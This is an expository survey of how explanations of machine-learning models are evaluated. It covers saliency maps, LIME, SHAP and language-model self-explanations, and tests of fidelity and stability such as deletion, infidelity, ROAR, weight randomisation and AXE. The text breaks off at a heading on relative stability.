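# Judging whether an explanation of an AI model can be trusted: stability, fidelity and predictive accuracy

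## What would make an explanation of a model trustworthy?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a risk score or a label. A large model may use millions of numbers to do this, few of which mean anything to a reader on their own. An explanation is a statement of why the model gave its output. It may be a list of scores for the features of the input, a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, or a passage of text. The field that produces explanations, called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI, has many ways of making them but fewer of checking them, because usually nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with.

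Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and an explanation attributes the refusal to the applicant's low income. The bank could test the explanation by raising the income on the form, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model again. If the score stays the same, the explanation looks wrong. But this test can mislead, because the model may use income only in combination with something else, such as debts, so that changing income alone has no effect. The edited form may also describe a person unlike anyone in the training data, in which case the result is little evidence of how the model treats real applicants.

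If the score does jump, the bank has learned something about its model, but it would still need repayment records to find out whether people on low incomes are worse at repaying loans.

US credit rules require a lender's explanation to match what its model did. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on lending regulation, requires that the stated reasons for a refusal "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that marked an applicant down for the age of their car has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to creditworthiness.

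### Four kinds of explanation

Gradient saliency is the simplest method for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a hypothetical model whose score for "dog" is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Real networks are not linear, but near any one image I the score is approximately linear, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels. The saliency map displays the magnitude of w at each pixel, so bright spots are where a small change would move the score most. These maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Grad-CAM, a common related method, uses a late layer of the network instead and produces a coarser heatmap.

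LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model as a black box. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches of the image, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This simple stand-in is called a surrogate model. LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f near the input, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. The weights in g are the explanation.

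SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Features join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in expected output when it joins. Since the credit depends on who has already joined, SHAP averages over all M! possible orders of the M features:

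φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over the orders in which features can join, S is the set of features that joined before feature i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The scores and the model's average output add up to exactly the output for this input. Saliency, LIME and SHAP are all feature attributions, which score each feature for its contribution.

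The fourth kind is the self-explanation, a language model's own account of why it answered as it did. Unlike the other three kinds, which are computed from the model's behaviour, a self-explanation is more text from the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that gives different heart disease assessments for two patients who differ only in age. A good explanation of either assessment should therefore mention age. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that self-explanations reflect any real introspection, because the same process generates the explanation and the answer.

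### The model and the world

"The model relied on income" and "income matters to whether people repay" are separate claims, and an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other.

An explanation can accurately describe how a model makes predictions even when the patterns the model uses don't hold in the world. A text classifier in the LIME paper sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the word drove the predictions even though it has nothing to do with religion. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on ordinary websites about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%.

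For the opposite case, suppose the bank's score is the applicant's savings, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the model never uses income. Savings and income are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.8. The applicant is two standard deviations below average on both, so the score is −2. To compute SHAP values, someone has to decide what score to expect when only income is known.

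- The *interventional* rule fills in savings from the whole population, whatever the income. Knowing income then changes nothing: income gets 0 and savings gets the full −2.
- The *observational* rule fills in the savings typical of people with that income, for an expected score of 0.8 × −2 = −1.6. Income earns −1.6 if it joins first and 0 if it joins after savings, so its average is −0.8. Savings gets the remaining −1.2.

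Under the second rule, the explanation attributes part of the prediction to income, which the model never used. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same problem in real health data. They fitted a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but observational SHAP still attributed part of the prediction to it because it correlates with the inputs. This is false as a description of the model, though it reflects a real correlation in the data between body mass index and things that predict death.

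Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the interventional and observational rules depends on the purpose, and they support each with an experiment. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub, then moved each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. Following the interventional rankings lowered the predicted risk of default far more. This is not very surprising, because in a linear model the interventional score *is* the change in output from moving a feature to its average. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the observational ranking included more of those 40 among its top genes. That ranking is more useful to a biologist looking for the genes behind the response, who does not care which of several correlated genes the fitted model happened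 to pick.

*Learning from learning machines* (2021) describes an explanation as "fundamentally about the model", not about the world that generated the data. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, think some methods can be used to learn about the world, but insist on keeping that goal separate from auditing the model. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, while a scientist wants to learn from it and should do so only after several rounds of auditing. Even then, without further assumptions, the scientist learns about associations in the data-generating process (the real relation between features and outcome), not about causes. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, likewise hold that feature importance provides information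 about that process only under certain conditions.

### Why there is usually nothing to check against

A prediction can be checked against what happens, such as whether a borrower repays. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, real data contain no ground truth for explanations, and only simulations offer something like it. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, attribute this partly to users wanting different things from an explanation. For example, the engineer of a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation, while its driver may want a short one.

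A more basic difficulty is that the bank has no agreed way to reduce all the numbers in its model to "because of your income", even though it can inspect every one of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method has to assume what it means for a feature to be absent, or what to compare the input with, and that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed. Such conflicts are common. The paper cites work by Krishna and colleagues on six methods and four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. With language models there is often a practical obstacle too, because many of them can only be queried from outside, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) points out.

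Researchers can get around this by explaining models that are simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew the right features, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence about small models but weaker evidence about the large models that people want LIME to explain.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility rather than its fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, while fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well it matches what the model does. They say people cannot judge fidelity by looking, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

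An explanation that helps people do better work is not necessarily trustworthy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and ignore those with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

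An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible, and such an explanation can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When it called a husky a wolf, the explanation was a patch of snow. This was faithful because the classifier did rely on snow, absurd as that is as a way to identify wolves. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 afterwards. The explanation would have failed a common check on heatmaps, which is whether they fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the animal. Yang and colleagues rightly list that check under "persuasibility", their term for how useful and understandable an explanation is to people, and not under fidelity.

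An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation that comes with it for the model's actual reasoning. Language models make this problem worse because they are good at writing fluent text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the demand for user-friendly explanations may make them more plausible but less faithful.

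### Three indirect tests

Researchers therefore fall back on tests that need no correct explanation:

- **Stability:** compare the explanations for similar inputs, and treat large differences as a bad sign.
- **Fidelity:** use the explanation to say how the model should behave, for instance when a supposedly important feature disappears, and see whether it does.
- **Predictive accuracy:** see how well the model predicts new cases, on the theory that a model which predicts well has picked up something real for its explanations to reveal.

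Most of the dispute about these tests is over what passing them proves. A condition is *necessary* for a claim if the claim cannot be true without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the claim. If stability is necessary for fidelity, an unstable explanation is unfaithful, but a stable one may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg take roughly this view, in which one pair of similar inputs with similar outputs but different explanations counts against a method, while proving the method faithful could require checking the entire input space. Even counting such a pair against a method assumes that the model used similar reasoning to reach the similar outputs, which may not be true.

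A test that can't prove an explanation trustworthy is still useful if good explanations pass it more often than bad ones, because a pass is then some evidence. Such evidence may be the most one can hope for, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of fidelity instead. Yang and colleagues note that even an explanation that closely matches a model can be a poor one to rely on if the model is poorly trained.

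### Terms

Researchers don't use the same terms for the same properties. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that papers use "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property. "Consistency" is the most confusing term. Some authors use it to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, it means that different models that make similar predictions get similar explanations. It could also naturally describe two explanation methods giving the same result. Lundberg and Lee use it for the mathematical rule that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's score must not go down.

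The terms below avoid the word.

| Term | What changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | the input, slightly | the model and the explanation method |
| Retraining stability | the sample of data used to train the model | the input, the kind of model and the method |
| Agreement between models | the model | the input or task, and the method |
| Agreement between methods | the explanation method | the model and the input |

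An explanation can be too stable. If a small change to the input flips the model's prediction, the explanation should change too. Two models can also make nearly the same predictions using different features, in which case faithful explanations of them must differ.

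## How can fidelity be tested when no correct explanation is known?

Researchers have several tests that check an explanation by running the model. These tests often disagree, largely because they use different inputs.

### Comparing a surrogate with the model

The simplest test applies to explanations that are themselves models, such as the linear surrogate that LIME fits. The tester samples new inputs near the original input x, runs both the model and the surrogate on them, and measures how often their labels match or how far apart their output scores are. The tester can apply the same test to feature scores, as Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. The feature scores φ become the coefficients of a linear formula, which predicts the output at a nearby input n as m(x) + φ·(n − x). The tester compares this prediction with the model's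 actual output m(n).

A surrogate can agree closely with a model even if it names the wrong features. Suppose the bank's model approves everyone whose savings exceed some threshold, and the applicant is far above it. The model approves every nearby input too, so a surrogate that always outputs "approve" matches it perfectly on those inputs, whichever features it names. Sampling from further away helps, but then a linear formula has to approximate the model over a wider range of inputs.

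A surrogate can also approximate a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. In the earlier example, the bank's score was the applicant's savings, and income had a correlation of 0.8 with savings. A surrogate that multiplies income by 0.8 would account for 64% of the variation in the score among real applicants, though the model never uses income. To catch the mistake, the tester has to change income and savings separately. This means inventing people with large savings and tiny incomes, or the reverse, and the training data may contain very few people like that.

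Most problems with fidelity tests come from the choice between real and artificial inputs. When features occur together in real inputs, testing their effects separately requires artificial inputs, but the model's behaviour on those may not be what anyone wanted to explain.

### Deleting and keeping features

Deletion tests use only the ranking of the features. The tester removes the top-ranked ones, usually by replacing them with something neutral such as an average value or a blank, and records how far the model's score for its chosen label falls. That fall is the *comprehensiveness* of the explanation:

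comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

A large value is good, because it suggests that the explanation has found features the model needed. The tester can also do the reverse, keeping the top features and removing everything else:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(top features alone)

Here a small value is good, because the top features are then enough to produce the output by themselves.

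Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree even when an explanation names a word the model does use. Suppose a film review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word is enough for a classifier to call the review positive. An explanation that names only "wonderful" scores well on sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because deleting "wonderful" leaves "superb" in place. Deleting larger and larger groups of words would eventually remove both and show that the classifier depends on them.

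A more serious problem is that a model may fail on an altered input because it has never seen anything like it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. In a deletion test, that drop would make the random choice of pixels look like an excellent explanation. But when they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

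### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order:

INFD(φ, f, x) = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is a random perturbation that the tester subtracts from the input features x. I·φ is the change in output we should see if the scores φ are right, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so a perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

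For example, the model f = 3a + b outputs 4 for the input (1, 1). One explanation gives the scores (3, 1), which are the model's true weights. Another gives (2, 2), splitting the credit equally. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

| Deletion | Actual drop in output | Drop expected from (3, 1) | Drop expected from (2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a and b together | 4 | 4 | 4 |

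If the tester deletes one feature at a time, each equally often, the explanation (3, 1) has an infidelity of 0 and (2, 2) has ((2 − 3)² + (2 − 1)²)/2 = 1. If the tester always deletes both features together, both explanations have an infidelity of 0. So does any other pair that adds up to 4, including (0, 4), which assigns 0 to the feature that matters most.

Trying every combination of deletions works here, but not when features interact. Suppose the model is f = a × b, again at (1, 1). Deleting a, deleting b and deleting both each reduce the output by 1. To fit the single deletions, the scores must be (1, 1), but to fit the joint deletion, they must add up to 1. No pair of scores does both, so even the best attribution has some infidelity, and which one is best depends on how often the tester makes each deletion.

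Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice of perturbation:

- For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient.
- For setting one feature at a time to zero, it is occlusion, which scores each feature by the drop its own removal causes.
- For deleting groups of features with a particular set of weights, it is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates.
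- For a single jump from the input to a fixed baseline, any explanation whose contributions add up to the total change is optimal.

So the choice of perturbations nearly determines which explanation method scores best. Rawal and colleagues object that a perturbation test may simply reward methods that share its assumptions. Yeh and colleagues regard this dependence more as a feature, since the tester is supposed to specify which changes are of interest. These views are compatible, because an infidelity score is informative if the tester had a reason to care about those perturbations, but not very informative if they were a software package's default. The risk seems real for tabular data, because Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) report in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* that fidelity results often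 change when researchers adjust the test's settings.

For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches. They argue that removing scattered pixels loses little information because the surrounding pixels remain. They also show that smoothing an explanation can lower its infidelity.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the problem of strange inputs by letting the network get used to them. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

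1. Train a network, then use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

The study tested 18 explanation methods on three image collections, training five networks for every setting. Its controls were a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

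Three standard methods did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal: plain gradients; integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one; and Guided BackProp, which computes the gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps, while VarGrad takes their variance.

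It is less clear that ROAR measures fidelity. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, object that the retrained model and its data differ from the originals. Hooker and colleagues had already argued that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is plausible, but if accuracy does not fall, the original model may still have relied on the missing features. If two features carry the same information and the model uses only one of them, removing that one does not lower a retrained model's accuracy, so a correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues accept this and recommend testing many levels of removal, so that a sudden fall in accuracy shows when the last of a redundant group has been removed.

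They also tested why retraining matters, using artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They removed the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

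*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes a simple case in which ROAR gives a better score to an explanation method that ignores the model. Each input is the result of two fair coin tosses, one red and one blue, and the label is the red result. Suppose a method correctly names red for models that use red and blue for (bad) models that use blue. When the blue coin is removed, a retrained model can still predict the label from the red one, so the method gets a lower score for a correct explanation. A method that always names red gets a perfect score but conveys nothing about any model. ROAR measures how much the removed features reveal about the label, which depends partly on the data rather than the model.

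The same thing happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred finished saliency maps, which cannot add any information about the network. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another crude filter improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant of the test meant to reduce such confounds, had the same weakness. The likely reason is the one Yeh and colleagues gave for removing squares. Pixels deleted according to a blurred map form something closer to a rectangle, and on photographs of birds, deleting a random rectangle covering half the image left retrained networks with 28% accuracy, compared with 71% after deleting a random half of the pixels.

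This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR, but they want researchers to report each method's score together with how blurry its maps are.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the images unchanged but replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. They recomputed the saliency map after each step. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so a map that describes what the network learned should change. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

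Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided BackProp and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. These crisp, attractive maps look much like the output of an edge detector.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on how one compares the maps. In a map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image shows through whatever the gradient is, and someone comparing the maps by eye could easily miss that the scores had become meaningless.

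Failing this check is strong evidence against a method, at least for debugging a model. Passing is weak evidence for it, because a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily.

Whether a method fails a sanity check may depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided BackProp highlighted the object that each network had to use, and its maps were visibly different from a random network's. When a picture has only one prominent object, a faithful map and an edge map may look much the same. So Guided BackProp can respond to what a network has learned, but the original experiments show that we shouldn't assume it has done so on a given image.

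### AXE: testing only on real data

Rawal and colleagues want to avoid artificial inputs and retrained models altogether. Their framework, AXE (short for ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), is for tables of data and rests on three principles:

- **Local contextualisation:** the evaluation must allow the best explanation to differ between inputs.
- **Model relativism:** it must allow the best explanation to differ between models.
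- **On-manifold evaluation:** the verdict must not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the data. (The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.)

Local contextualisation and model relativism rule out benchmarks with fixed correct answers, such as the weights of a linear model. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, a benchmark that checks only signs and order gives a perfect result to any two positive scores with the larger one first, and would do the same if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01. On-manifold evaluation rules out deletion tests and infidelity. Rawal and colleagues argue that an explanation of how the model behaves on one input shouldn't depend on how the model behaves on a different, synthetic input.

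AXE takes an explanation's top n features and finds the k rows of the dataset that are most similar to the input on those features alone. It then checks whether the average of the model's outputs for those neighbours predicts its output for the input. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over the whole dataset. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, a network classified a patient as diabetic. With the top four features and five neighbours, SHAP's explanation scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

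One comparison of AXE with a perturbation test uses a model that outputs 1 whenever the first of two features is positive, with (2, 2) as the input. An explanation that names the first feature scores about 1.0 on AXE, and one that names the second scores about 0.5. Both score zero on the perturbation test until the perturbations are large enough to push the first feature below 0, and by then many of the altered inputs lie outside the data.

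An engineer can build a model that behaves differently on artificial inputs and so misleads explanation methods that use them. For their main experiment, Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from credit and criminal justice data. Each model based its decisions about real people on sex or race, but led LIME or SHAP towards a harmless decoy feature. The researchers then wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature as most important and others naming a decoy, and checked which ones each test scored higher. AXE scored the correct explanations higher for all ten models, giving them between 0.955 and 1.000 and the decoys no more than 0.765. A test that perturbs the supposedly important features failed to score the correct explanations higher for three models, and one that perturbs the unimportant features failed for seven.

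AXE got its perfect record on a test it could hardly fail, because each model decided by a single feature and neighbours who matched on that feature nearly always got the same decision. A follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, restates the principles for groups of models that perform about equally well. Explanations of these models should differ if the models work differently on real data, but match if the models differ only on artificial inputs. The paper's table of results repeats the 2025 numbers, so it adds no new evidence that AXE works.

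AXE can give a wrong explanation a high score when features are correlated. Suppose the bank approves everyone with above-average savings. Predicting each decision from applicants with similar savings will be right nearly every time. But if savings and income are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, income alone is enough to guess the decision about 80% of the time, so an explanation that wrongly names income would also score well. As the correlation approaches 1, the gap between the two scores disappears. Rawal and colleagues might accept this, because they hold that a good explanation helps people predict the model, and income does. But an explanation that names income would be no use to an applicant who asks whether a raise would change the bank's decision.

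### Testing SHAP inside a language model

Language models allow another kind of test, because researchers can change things inside the model as well as in its input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrote the activity of one layer as a list of 32,768 features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one recognisable concept.

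They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these features and predicts whether a film review is positive, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's answer. They then increased features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far its next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". If the SHAP scores are faithful to GPT-2, features with large scores should have large effects (importance), and features with positive scores should shift the prediction towards "wonderful" (direction).

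The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects, over 116 features.

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP's importance correlations were modest but statistically significant, even after correction for the number of tests. Its direction correlations were not distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's plain weights, which require no extra computation, were a much better guide to direction. Agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right. On the neural-network probe, SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another (0.42 to 0.80) far more strongly than any of them did with the measured effects.

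Part of the problem is that the SHAP scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences, and a feature may push the output one way in one sentence and the other way in the next. When Xie and Al-Moubayed scored each sentence separately and counted only active features, the direction correlation for the linear probe rose from −0.31 to 0.14, which is still low.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. After they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the features whose activity had changed, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.52. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did have an effect. They suspect that a deletion changes many features,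 each by too little to detect.

However, SHAP explained the probe, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. If the probe relies on features that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word, SHAP could be entirely right about the probe and still fail this test. The study is good evidence that SHAP scores for a probe are a poor guide to the underlying language model, at least for this small model and task, but it doesn't show whether SHAP or the probe caused the failure.

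### Why the tests rank methods differently

Guided BackProp fails the weight-randomisation check on ordinary photographs but passes the version with two objects. In ROAR, it does worse than randomly chosen pixels when used alone, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad applied to Guided BackProp scored highest on one dataset of bird photographs. Plain gradients pass the randomisation check but also do worse than random pixels in ROAR.

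Even when the correct scores are known, which explanation method does best can depend on how its scores are compared with them. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and a method based on shuffling feature values on two kinds of simple model, logistic regression and naive Bayes. In both, the log odds of the prediction are a sum with one term per feature, so the terms can serve as the correct scores. Over 20 datasets, the shuffling method did best when they compared rankings, and LIME did best when they compared the scores by distance or angle. In some cases, the rank correlation between LIME's or SHAP's scores and the correct ones was small or negative.

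This result is less damning than it sounds, because the correct scores used by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also depend on what the input is compared with. For logistic regression, a feature's correct score is its weight times its value, which amounts to comparing the input with zero. SHAP compares it with the average. For a feature with weight 2, value 5 and average 5, the "correct" score is 10 and SHAP's is 0, and neither is a mistake. This difference may partly explain why they found that rescaling the data beforehand had a large effect on the results, especially for logistic regression.

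### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, the scores for that model are the sums of the scores for the other two. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, the scores from a complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model responds to changes near the input.

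Suppose a model's only feature is savings, and its output is 0 for someone with no savings and 1 for the applicant. Completeness forces the score for savings to be 1, however the output varies at other levels of savings. The score is the same whether the output is rising or falling at the applicant's level, so the applicant can't learn from it whether saving more would help.

The theorem is about what someone can infer from the scores, not about whether disagreement between methods is unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey take it to be. It proves that complete and linear methods can fail in this way, not that they always do, and it doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. It also shows that a good test result may mean little. Under Yeh and colleagues' measure, any complete explanation gets a perfect infidelity score for a single jump to its baseline, even if it is useless for predicting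 the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model on the relevant changes to answer it, which can work better than a more complicated attribution method.

### Several explanations that all pass

Different explanations of the same network can also pass every test in use. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of a and b is true might compute "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". These two procedures give the same output for every input, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot show which one the network carries out.

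Looking inside a network may not identify a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves, and for algorithms that they could match to the network's internal activity by intervening on it. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place.

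Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. The other is to adopt stricter criteria, for those who think that understanding a network means knowing which procedure it actually follows. Their networks were tiny. Nobody could list all the candidates in a large model, so a researcher who finds one circuit that passes usually won't know how many others would pass.

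## How is stability across similar inputs measured, and how stable are explanations?

Fidelity tests compare an explanation with the model, while stability tests compare it only with the explanations of similar inputs.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons for requiring stability. First, an explanation should be valid around an input, not just at a single point, so it should stay roughly constant nearby. Second, people apply explanations to nearby cases. For example, an applicant who hears that debts caused a refusal may pay some off and reapply with slightly different details. If the explanation barely changes across these nearby inputs, people can use it in place of the model there. Both reasons assume that an explanation should cover a neighbourhood of inputs, whereas a gradient strictly describes the model at one point.

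### The local Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and take the largest ratio they can find near the input:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here φ(x) is the list of feature scores and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. This quantity is called the local Lipschitz estimate because mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if its ratio of this kind has an upper limit. Lower values mean more stable explanations.

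Suppose a method scores one applicant's income at 0.6 and debts at 0.1. For another applicant, whose inputs are 0.1 away, it scores them at 0.2 and 0.5. The distance between the two sets of scores is √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 5.7. The estimate for the first applicant is at least about 5.7, and higher if another neighbour gives a larger ratio.

Finding the worst neighbour is difficult because each try requires computing a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. For categorical data, where a tiny change makes no sense, they use a finite-sample version that considers only examples from the dataset within ε of x. This version is easy to compute and avoids artificial inputs, but it is a weaker test because the dataset may contain few close neighbours.

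### Maximum sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues proposed a simpler measure alongside infidelity. *Maximum sensitivity* is the largest change in the explanation for any input within a radius r of the original, without dividing by the distance between the inputs. For the two applicants above, the change is 0.57.

Leaving out the division by input distance matters for networks built from ReLUs, units that output either their input or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose the bank's score is the larger of the applicant's savings and income, both on a standard scale. The gradient is (1, 0) for savings of 1.00 and income of 0.99, so only savings matters, and (0, 1) for savings of 0.99 and income of 1.00. The score is 1.00 both times, but the explanations differ by 1.41 and the inputs by 0.014, a ratio of 100. For pairs of inputs even closer to the point where savings equal income, one on each side, the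 ratio grows without limit, while maximum sensitivity stays at 1.41.

Testers usually estimate maximum sensitivity by random sampling. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, adds random noise to the input several times and records the largest change in the explanation. It also reports the mean change, called average sensitivity. Random sampling can only underestimate the true maximum, and deliberate searches often find much larger changes.

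### Relative stability

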